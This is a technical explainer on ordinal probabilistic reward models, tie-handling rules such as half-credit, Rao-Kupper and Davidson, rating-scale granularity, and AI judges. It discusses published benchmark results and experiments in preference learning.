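The paper treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model is uncertain, and suggests that several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. But comparisons of a single pair can't determine the shape of a rating distribution, just as they can't determine PURM's variances. Suppose A always gets a 3, while B gets less than 3 with probability 0.56, exactly 3 with probability 0.24 and more than 3 with probability 0.20. A's chances of winning, tying and losing are the same as in the earlier example, so the loss is too.

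Comparing A with other outputs narrows down its possible rating distributions. For example, comparisons with an output that always got a 3 would show how often A gets more than 3. But the rating distributions of real outputs are also unknown, and a training set usually compares each output with only a few others. The network therefore has to infer the shape of A's distribution from similar outputs elsewhere in the data.

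### Three separate reasons for the low cost

OPRM's low cost has three sources, which have different effects.

The strict win probability, the chance that A's rating is higher than B's, is a finite sum. Calculating it directly on a nine-point scale takes 36 products, one for each winning cell in the joint table. A running total reduces this to eight. The developer moves up the scale, keeps a total of B's probabilities so far (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in the five-point example), multiplies each total by A's probability for the next rating, and adds the products. The work grows in proportion to the number of categories, so a 100-point scale needs only 99 products. Unlike sampling, the sum gives an exact probability and an exact gradient.

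OPRM can produce the whole distribution over ratings in one forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the text, when each rating is a single token. Common tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, store each digit from 0 to 9 as one token but usually split larger numbers into several. On a scale from 1 to 20, the token "1" could be a complete rating or the start of 15, so the model would need further passes to tell them apart. This limits the number of categories that OPRM can read from the vocabulary in one pass, even though the sum could handle many more.

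A Bradley-Terry model also scores an output in one forward pass, so OPRM saves computation only relative to models that write an explanation first. The model in *IRPM* (2026), for example, writes a critique of the output and then a score. The probability of each score depends on the critique, and there are too many possible critiques to sum over. IRPM therefore samples several critiques and scores for each output and compares the scores of the chosen output with those of the rejected one. This estimates the same kind of preference probability that OPRM calculates exactly, and it takes more computation but gives a written reason for each score.

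Scoring outputs separately also saves computation when there are many candidates. OPRM or a Bradley-Terry model can rank 32 outputs in 32 passes, while a pairwise judge would need 496 passes to compare every pair.

The third source is that OPRM adds no output head. It keeps the layer that predicts the next token, which conventional reward models replace. OPRM therefore remains an ordinary language model and can run on software built to serve such models quickly. Keeping this layer does not reduce the arithmetic, because a layer that scores an entire vocabulary is much larger than one that produces a single number.

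To compare OPRM with a Bradley-Terry model, the team trained both on the same base, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. The figures are averages of three runs.

| | OPRM | Bradley-Terry | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 6.9 hours | 7.3 hours | 32 Nvidia H200 chips |
| Inference time | 2.1 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 4 Nvidia H200 chips |

The paper attributes the faster inference to the missing head, which lets OPRM run without modification on two optimised serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, because the Bradley-Terry model also needs just one pass per output and its preference formula is shorter than OPRM's. The 2.6-fold speedup therefore comes mostly from software support, and a Bradley-Terry model on an equally optimised program might close much of the gap. Training time differs by only about 5%.

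### How much the ordinal loss improves accuracy

The researchers trained versions of OPRM with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 preference pairs, mostly from two public datasets, Skywork Reward Preference and UltraFeedback. They then tested the models' accuracy on four benchmarks. In RewardBench and PPE Preference, the model picks the better of two outputs. PPE Correctness has 32 outputs per prompt for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and RMB includes both pairs and sets of five outputs.

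*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports in its abstract an improvement of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. These figures match the percentage-point gaps in average score between the 32-billion-parameter OPRM and two other models, GPT-4o and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
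| OPRM, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 66.8 |

This comparison says little about ordinal ratings as such, because the models also differ in size, base model and training data. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, had no special training as a reward model at all. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B is a Bradley-Terry model, and it beats OPRM on both PPE benchmarks. Its low average comes partly from RMB's harmlessness tests, where it picks the better of two outputs 51.0% of the time, compared with OPRM's 82.0%. On RMB's helpfulness pairs it is slightly ahead, at 83.0% against 82.1%. A gap that large on one topic probably has more to do with the training data or OPRM's prompt, which names harmlessness as a criterion, than with the formula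 for the preference probability. (The listed RewardBench score for DeepSeek-BTRM may also be wrong, since the paper's own breakdown by category averages 87.1.)

A better test changes only the loss. Training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. This is the best estimate of how much the ordinal loss contributes to the main results, and it is well below the headline figure.

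A second experiment points to a similar effect. Models with 7 billion parameters were trained to judge role-playing dialogues and tested on 500 questions, each with five to ten candidate responses. The overall scores average four measures, including pair accuracy and how often the top-scoring response was good.

| Training loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
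| Bradley-Terry, weighted by quality gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |

OPRM beat plain Bradley-Terry by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The method in the second row uses extra quality labels to give more weight to pairs whose outputs are far apart in quality, and it almost matches OPRM. This mildly favours OPRM, which reached the same level without those labels, but it also shows that a model with continuous scores can recover most of the difference.

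The 72-billion-parameter OPRM averaged 73.1, below the 32-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's unusually strong performance before any training as a judge. But on PPE Correctness, the larger model scored higher on all three tests of knowledge and mathematics. Most of its deficit came from a coding test, MBPP-Plus, where it scored 54.1 and the smaller model scored 66.2.

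These accuracy tests don't show whether a strict win probability of 0.56 means that 56% of judges would prefer that output. The paper also includes a calibration test, which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OPRM reduced this gap from 26.7% for the original Qwen model to 10.6%. But the test used single outputs and grouped the nine ratings into bad, normal and good. A model could do well on it and still give poor preference probabilities, particularly for two outputs in the same group.

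ritzzai's *OPRM* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contains the trained models in all four sizes, so other researchers can run the missing test.

### Categorical distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* trained a reward model with almost the same sum in 2023, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents its approach as new and doesn't cite the earlier paper. Besides the mean-and-variance model, the earlier paper introduced a categorical model that gives each output a probability for each of $n$ possible utilities. Its loss is the negative logarithm of a double sum over all pairs of utilities. Each pair counts as 1 if the chosen output's utility is higher, 0 if it is lower and 1/2 if the two are equal. For A and B in the five-point example, the sum is $0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68$ and the loss is 0.386, compared with OPRM's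 0.580.

The researchers took Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B and replaced its vocabulary layer with one whose ten outputs become the probabilities of ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the order of the utilities, so the even spacing doesn't affect it, but the spacing does affect the averages and variances that the researchers calculated afterwards. They also added a small bonus for spreading probability over more categories, because it made training more stable.

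The researchers tested both models on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the criterion could be inferred from the type of prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured $r^2$, the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between outputs' average utilities. A low value means that most of the variation is within the utility distributions of individual outputs.

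| Training data | Categorical model | Mean-and-variance model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Both, combined | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Both models produced relatively wider distributions when the data mixed two criteria, which is good evidence that comparisons alone can reveal disagreement across a whole dataset. The level of $r^2$ is harder to interpret, since the categorical model gave lower values on the same data, perhaps because of its bonus for spreading probability. A developer can therefore compare widths from one model across datasets, but shouldn't treat a single width as the true amount of disagreement.

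The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. For each prompt, each model scored a safe response and a harmful one. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The categorical model preferred it 32.1% of the time when responses were ranked by average utility. Ranking by the 1st percentile of the utility distribution, which penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike, lowered the rate to 13.4%. The categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% under either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

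In this experiment, predicting categories didn't improve the ranking of outputs, and the benefit came from using the lower end of the distribution. OPRM's gain of 1.1% to 2.1% suggests that predicting categories can help. The two projects differ in base model, training data, output layer and treatment of ties, so their results don't show why they disagree.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that reward models should predict distributions, and derives a formula for converting a distribution into a single effective reward that accounts for uncertainty. The OPRM paper suggests a simpler version for future work, subtracting a multiple of the variance or another measure of spread from the average rating. *ODRPO* (2026) keeps the reward as a discrete grade but treats the grades as ordered levels when updating the language model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reports a 2.47% relative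 improvement over GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses the grades as ordinary numbers.

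## What to do when two ratings are equal

Ties are common in ordinal ratings and almost never occur in continuous scores. In the five-point example, A and B get equal grades with probability 0.24. A developer who wants a single preference probability has to decide how to count these ties, and the result can range from 0.56 to 0.74 depending on the rule.

### Three rules for the tie mass

Let $W$ be the probability that A's rating is higher, $L$ the probability that it is lower, and $T$ the tie mass.

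| Rule | Formula | A over B | B over A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict win probability | $W$ | 0.56 | 0.20 | How often does A get a higher grade than B? |
| Half-credit rule | $W + T/2$ | 0.68 | 0.32 | How often would a judge pick A if equal grades led to a coin flip? |
| Untied share | $W/(W+L)$ | 0.737 | 0.263 | When the grades differ, how often is A's higher? |

Under the half-credit rule and the untied share, the figures for A and B add up to 1. The strict win probabilities add up to only 0.76, so 0.5 is not the neutral point. If A wins 40% of the time, loses 10% and ties 50%, its strict win probability is 0.40. A reader who forgot about the ties would conclude that B is preferred, although A wins four times as often.

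The rules always agree on which output of a pair is ahead, as long as the reader compares the strict figures for both outputs. They can disagree about which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. Suppose one pair has 10% wins, 1% losses and 89% ties, and another has 60% wins, 30% losses and 10% ties. The untied share is higher for the first pair (0.909 against 0.667), but the half-credit score is higher for the second (0.65 against 0.545). A developer deciding whether users would notice an improvement should distrust the 0.909, because the grades in the first pair differ only 11% of the time.

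If the aim is to predict a forced choice between A and B, the right rule depends on how judges would break ties. The half-credit rule assumes an even split, which gives A a share of 0.68. If judges favoured A in tied cases as often as in untied ones, A's total would equal its untied share, $0.56 + 0.24 \times 0.737 = 0.737$. Coarse grades hide small differences, so tied cases probably lean towards A, but less strongly than untied ones. The true figure would then lie between 0.68 and 0.737.

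The rule also affects any reward scores fitted to the result. In a Bradley-Terry model, the three probabilities correspond to score gaps between A and B of 0.24, 0.75 and 1.03.

### The half-credit rule as a rank statistic

Statisticians used the half-credit rule long before reward models existed. In 1947, Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published a test of whether one random variable tends to be larger than another. Their statistic, $U$, is the number of pairings, among all those that match an observation from one group with an observation from the other, in which the first is higher. Mann and Whitney assumed continuous distributions, which rule out ties. The usual extension to tied data adds half a point for each tie, and dividing $U$ by the number of pairings then estimates the half-credit probability.

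For example, suppose ten judges grade A and ten others grade B, and their grades match the two rating distributions exactly. A gets one 2, three 3s, four 4s and two 5s. B gets one 1, two 2s, four 3s, two 4s and one 5. Of the 100 pairings, A wins 56, ties 24 and loses 20, so $U = 56 + 12 = 68$ and the estimate is 0.68.

Ranking all 20 grades together, from lowest to highest, gives the same result and shows why a tie counts as one half. Equal grades share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the seven 3s, in positions 5 to 11, each get rank 8. A's ten ranks add up to 123. The lowest possible total for ten grades is 55 (ranks 1 to 10), and the difference is again 68.

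In psychology, the probability of superiority is the chance that a member of one group scores higher than a member of another. In 2000, András Vargha and Harold Delaney proposed a version for ordinal data that adds half the probability of a tie. Some writers use the older name for both versions, so it's worth checking which one a paper reports.

*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, applies the half-credit rule before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Six generators produce videos for each prompt, giving 15 pairings. In each pairing, the generator with the higher score gets a point, and an exact tie gives each half a point. Ties between the AI judge's scores are negligible in practice because each score averages many ratings from 1 to 5.

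### Why the strict rule penalises equally good outputs

OPRM trains on the strict win probability alone. Suppose that two outputs are equally good and have the same rating distribution $p$. Each then wins half of the untied cases, and the tie mass is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)^2\right) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The sum of squares is smallest, at $1/K$, when all $K$ grades are equally likely. The strict win probability of two identical distributions is therefore at most $(1 - 1/K)/2$, which is below 0.5.

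| Categories | Highest strict win probability | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| 9 | 0.444 | 0.811 |
| Bradley-Terry, equal scores | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Reaching even this ceiling requires a completely flat distribution. If both outputs always get a 7, the strict win probability is zero and the loss is infinite.

The loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log W = -\log\frac{W}{W+L} - \log(1 - T)$$

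The first part is the loss that the untied share would give, and the second is a penalty that grows with the tie mass. In the five-point example, the preference contributes 0.3054 and the ties contribute 0.2744, for a total of 0.5798. The penalty arises because the model assigns probability to ties, but annotators who must pick a winner never record one, so training removes that probability.

Penalizing ties flattens the distributions. Suppose two outputs both have the grade distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and annotators split evenly on which is better. Averaging the training targets for the two possible choices gives (0.122, 0.216, 0.324, 0.216, 0.122), so training moves probability from the middle grade to the others. Under the half-credit rule, the average gradient for the same pair is zero. A wide distribution from OPRM may therefore reflect the penalty on ties as well as uncertainty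 about quality.

The model can also avoid ties by giving equally good outputs different distributions. If A gets a 1 or a 5 with equal probability and B always gets a 3, each wins half the time and they never tie. The loss is then 0.693, the lowest possible for an evenly split pair. These distributions make A look controversial and B mediocre, but the annotators' choices contain no evidence of either. The model can't avoid ties this way when there are only two categories.

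The penalty for ties is a flaw when two outputs deserve the same grade, as with two correct solutions to the same equation. It also makes the strict win probability a poor estimate of how often a judge would choose an output.

But the same penalty is useful when a developer needs a winner and the model starts out giving nearly everything the same grade. Suppose both outputs get a 7 with probability 0.98 and a 6 or an 8 with probability 0.01 each. Under the half-credit rule, the gradient that raises the chosen output's logit for 8 is about 0.01. Under the strict rule it is about 0.49, roughly 50 times as large, because the target depends only on the few cases in which the chosen output wins. The categorical model in *Distributional Preference Learning* gives half credit for ties, so it would learn much less from such a pair.

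Ties are also a problem after training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that accuracy fell by 8.7% to 17.5% when OPRM's reward score was the most likely grade instead of the average, mainly because this produced too many ties.

### Models that give ties their own probability

When annotators can declare a tie, a preference model can predict three outcomes instead of two. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classic extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that include ties as the third outcome.

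P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences, and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. In the Bradley-Terry model the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution around the score gap $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, so a threshold of $\log\theta$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}} = \sigma(d - \log\theta)$$

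$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\, P(A \succ B)\, P(B \succ A)$$

The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry when $\theta = 1$. Two equally good outputs tie with probability $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$.

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds between winning and losing to stay the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

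$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}}$$

Here $\nu = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry model, and equally good outputs tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$. Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good outputs tie half the time in both models. With these values and the earlier scores of 1.9 and 1.2, the models give:

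| Model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Half-credit rule | Untied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.668 | 0 | 0.332 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 0.402 | 0.456 | 0.142 | 0.630 | 0.739 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0.344 | 0.485 | 0.171 | 0.587 | 0.668 |

In Davidson's model, A's share of the untied comparisons always equals the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. In Rao and Kupper's model, that share is further from 0.5 when the two items differ in strength, because the threshold turns narrow wins into ties, which removes a larger fraction of the weaker item's wins than of the stronger item's.

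Rao and Kupper's model reproduces the five-point example exactly with a gap of 0.81 and $\theta = 1.77$. Davidson's also does, with a gap of 1.03 and $\nu = 0.36$, so one pair can't show which model is right. Across many pairs, both models are more restrictive than rating distributions, because once the tie parameter is fixed, every pair with the same score gap has the same tie rate. Two rating distributions can have the same average and still rarely tie, if one has two peaks and the other is concentrated between them.

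Many datasets don't let annotators declare a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyzed the case where annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough of these choices learns the half-credit probability. In the table's Rao-Kupper example that is 0.630, which corresponds to a gap of 0.53 instead of 0.7. Liu, Ge and Zhu call this shrinkage a bias and show that it never exceeds $\log\big((1+\theta^2)/2\theta\big)$, or 0.51 for $\theta = 3$. But the smaller gap predicts the forced choices correctly and leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. The shrinkage matters when a developer uses the size of the gap, as in reinforcement learning.

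### Ties in the training of recent models

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the Rao-Kupper model to train a reward model for generated video. Professional annotators compared about 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, and could choose a tie for each. With $\theta = 5$, the value the researchers chose, two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying, and a video must score 1.61 points higher than the other to have an even chance of winning.

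On held-out pairs, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave many tied videos very different scores, while the Rao-Kupper model's gaps for ties clustered near zero. This was predictable, because the Rao-Kupper loss on a tied pair is lowest when the scores are equal and the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for ties. The result shows that the Rao-Kupper model learned to recognise ties, but doesn't establish that it ranks the other pairs better. (The paper's printed formula for "A preferred" has $\theta$ on the wrong term, so the three probabilities for a gap of 0.7 add up to 0.895 instead of 1.) *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video generation, uses the same type of loss and the same value of $\theta$, 5.

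Chen and colleagues tested whether ties help when a language model learns directly from comparisons through DPO. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered translation quality. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, the same pairs did not lower quality, and the trained model stayed closer to the original one for a given level of quality. The researchers found the same pattern in summarisation.

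They also checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones in new data. The figures below are for the setting with the highest accuracy, and each Davidson figure uses that model's own rule for declaring a tie.

| Training | Rule | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, all pairs | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
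| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| Davidson loss, all pairs | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Training only on clear pairs made the model overconfident on tied pairs, to which it mostly gave preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. The two tie models performed almost equally well, which suggests that including a term for ties matters more than its exact form. However, these ties come from an automatic metric, and human judges might use a different threshold. AI judges disagree about what counts as a tie. When Liu, Ge and Zhu used two open models to label ties in a dataset of over 160,000 pairs, Llama3-70B found 847 and Qwen2-72B found 3,553.

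Equal grades don't always mean equal quality, so developers can make only limited use of them as training data. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected pass or fail grades for single videos. Their loss treats two passes as a tie with a target preference probability of 0.5, which pulls the scores of passing videos together. They wanted to stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos very high scores for superficial features, since a video generator could learn to exploit those features. They left out pairs of failures because one failed video may be far worse than another, and they argued that treating such pairs as ties would make the reward model less able to distinguish between videos.

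Reliable ties can also correct a model's mistakes. For instance, two equally good answers of very different lengths are evidence that length alone shouldn't affect the score. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the tied pairs that a model trained on ordinary preferences scores most differently, because an irrelevant feature is probably influencing those scores. Training on this small subset reduced the model's reliance on such features about as much as training on a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

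## How the number of categories changes the inferred preference

A scale with fewer categories produces more ties, because outputs that would receive neighbouring grades on a finer scale receive the same grade. The inferred preference therefore depends on the number of categories, even when the judges' opinions stay the same. Adding categories removes ties, but it only adds information if judges can tell the new levels apart.

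### Merging categories in the five-point example

In the five-point example, A's rating distribution is (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and B's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose the developer merges grades 1 and 2 into "poor", keeps 3 as "acceptable" and merges 4 and 5 into "good". A's distribution becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and B's becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If the developer instead uses only "fail" (1 to 3) and "pass" (4 and 5), A's distribution is (0.4, 0.6) and B's is (0.7, 0.3).

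| Categories | A wins | Tie | B wins | Half-credit rule | Untied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.675 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.778 |

The judges' opinions are the same in every row, but the strict win probability falls by a quarter and the share of wins among untied comparisons rises. The win probability hardly changes when each tie counts as half a win.

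Merging categories turns wins and losses between the merged grades into ties and leaves all other comparisons unchanged, so the strict win probability can never rise. Going from five categories to three lowers A's strict win probability by 0.05 and B's by 0.04. The half-credit figure changes by half the difference, only 0.005.

A's untied share rises because the comparisons that became ties, those between neighbouring grades, were close. A won them by odds of only 1.25 to 1 (0.05 against 0.04), compared with 2.8 to 1 over all untied comparisons. A developer who compares untied shares from two projects could therefore mistake the effect of a coarser scale for a bigger difference in quality.

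The effect is larger if a developer treats the strict win probability as a Bradley-Terry preference probability. The implied reward gap between A and B is then 0.24 with five categories, 0.04 with three and −0.32 with two, so the two-category scale appears to favour B. Under the half-credit rule, the gap shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.62.

Merging can also reverse a preference under every tie rule. Suppose one output always gets a 2 on a three-point scale, while another gets a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The first output wins 60% of the time. If the developer merges grades 1 and 2, those wins become ties, so the second output wins 40% of the time and the first never wins.

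### How far the underlying preference can be from the ratings

Suppose judges form a continuous impression of each output but report only the category it falls into. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the underlying scores and $R_A$ and $R_B$ the ratings. If judges use the same cut points for both outputs, a higher score can never lead to a lower rating, so the ratings bound the underlying preference probability, $P(S_A > S_B)$.

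If A's rating is higher than B's, then A's score must be higher too, because a score equal to or below B's could not have earned a higher rating. So every win in the ratings is also a win in the scores. In the other direction, if A's score is higher, its rating is either higher than B's or equal to it. Therefore

$$P(R_A > R_B) \;\le\; P(S_A > S_B) \;\le\; P(R_A > R_B) + P(R_A = R_B)$$

The underlying probability that A is preferred to B lies between the probability that A is rated higher than B and that probability plus the probability of a tie. The proof holds for any distribution of scores, whether or not the scores are independent. It fails if a strict judge grades A and a lenient judge grades B, because their cut points differ.

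| Categories | Lowest possible preference for A | Highest possible preference for A | Largest error of the half-credit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The half-credit figure is the midpoint of the interval, so it can be wrong by at most half the tie mass. With three or five categories, the whole interval lies above 0.5, so the ratings alone are enough to establish that A would win most comparisons of the underlying scores, but with two categories they are not.

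The limits can't be tightened without further assumptions. If A's scores lie above B's within every category, A wins every tied comparison and the upper limit is exact. Most real cases are less extreme. For example, take the two normal scores from the discussion of Thurstone's model, with means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, for which the underlying preference probability is 0.638. Dividing the scores into equally wide categories gives:

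| Width of each category | Tie mass | Strict win probability | Half-credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.628 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.635 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.638 |

Halving the width of the categories roughly halves the number of ties. As the categories narrow, the strict win probability approaches the underlying probability slowly, but the half-credit estimate is within 0.01 of it even when the categories are one standard deviation wide. For smooth distributions like these, a developer who uses the half-credit rule gains little from a finer scale.

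### Why extra categories may add no information

The calculation above assumes that judges use the finer categories accurately. Suppose instead that a developer splits each of the five grades into an upper and a lower half, and judges who can't tell the halves apart choose between them at random. Half of the old ties remain ties, a quarter become wins for A, and a quarter become wins for B. The longer scale seems more decisive because this noise raises A's strict win probability from 0.56 to 0.62 and lowers the tie mass from 0.24 to 0.12. The half-credit figure stays at 0.68.

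The bound also becomes misleading in this case. It narrows to between 0.62 and 0.74, but the "underlying score" now includes the judges' random choices.

Extra categories don't reduce ties if judges ignore them. Suppose judges give every output a 7, 8 or 9, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Two outputs then tie with probability $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. This probability is the same whether the scale starts at 1, 5 or −100, because judges use only three of its points.

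### How many categories people can use

In *The Information of Elementary Auditory Displays* (1952), Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones of different pitch by number. They rarely confused four tones but often made mistakes with larger sets. However many tones he used, their answers carried only about as much information as perfect identification of five or six tones would. The task had correct answers and the tones varied only in pitch, so the result is only a rough guide to how people judge the quality of text.

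In *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales* (2000), Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a recently visited shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four categories did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to discriminate between respondents. These measures improved up to about seven categories. With more than ten categories, people who repeated the questionnaire tended to give less consistent answers.

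In an earlier experiment, however, Matell and Jacoby compared scales with 2 to 19 points and concluded that reliability and validity didn't depend on the number of points (*Is There an Optimal Number of Alternatives for Likert Scale Items?*, 1971). Likert questionnaires add up answers to many items, which can recover fine distinctions from coarse answers. Averaging grades from many annotators can do the same. A developer with only one or two grades per output has more reason to follow Preston and Colman and use about seven to ten categories.

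### AI judges on five-point and ten-point scales

AI judges also tend to use only part of a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested 12 open models as judges, including three trained specifically for judging. Each judge rated responses to 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The judges rated every response separately on scales of 1–5 and 1–10, and the study sampled ten ratings per response.

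The ratings were inconsistent. The most stable judges repeated their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. Ratings also bunched near the top. On the ten-point scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8, and two of the stronger judges gave even rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a judge sees them in isolation.

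The team then checked how often the ratings agreed with the dataset's labels, which record GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Strict agreement requires the chosen response to be rated higher than the rejected one, and lenient agreement also accepts ties, so the difference is the tie rate. The first two rows below average the published figures over all 12 judges.

| Judge | Scale | Chosen rated higher | Tie | Rejected rated higher |
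|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Average of 12 | 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| Llama3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Moving to the ten-point scale raised strict agreement for every judge, but it also raised the share of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. On average, the longer scale removed ties from 17.6% of pairs. Correct orderings increased by 9.4 percentage points and incorrect ones by 8.2, only slightly better than breaking those ties at random. With half credit for ties, average agreement rose from 60.4% to 61.0%.

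The averages don't show how much the judges differed. Llama3 70B gained 11.1 points of correct orderings and 4.3 of incorrect ones, so it used the extra categories to distinguish quality. InternLM2.5 20B doubled its strict agreement, but its judgement did not improve, because it gained 17.4 points of correct orderings and 17.8 of incorrect ones, which is what splitting ties at random would produce.

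The ten-point prompt, as printed, describes ten levels but contains the instruction to write "an integer between 1 and 5", which makes the comparison less reliable. The averages above 8 show that judges did use the upper half of the scale, but the contradiction may have added noise.

A broader test was more favourable to the longer scale. Over ten benchmarks, with ties broken at random, the ten-point scale raised the average accuracy of seven judges by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Ten categories therefore seem likely to help capable judges modestly, though much less than the rise in strict agreement suggests.

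### Using the mean or the most likely score

A model's rating distribution contains more detail than the single grade it would write. If two outputs have average ratings of 7.1 and 7.3, the averages separate them even if 7 is the most likely grade for both. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much this extra detail matters in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

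The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B as judges without further training. Prometheus-2-7B had already been trained to evaluate text. Each judge rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a short explanation. The researchers took the probability of each score from the judge's next-token probabilities, then compared the two responses in each pair by their most likely scores or by their mean scores. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

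The tests used the RewardBench pairs and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Human judges had unanimously preferred one response in each of these MT-Bench pairs. When the model judges wrote no explanation, the mean outperformed the most likely score for every judge on both benchmarks, by 2.7 to 9.6 percentage points. In the full study, which also included prompts that showed both responses together, the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

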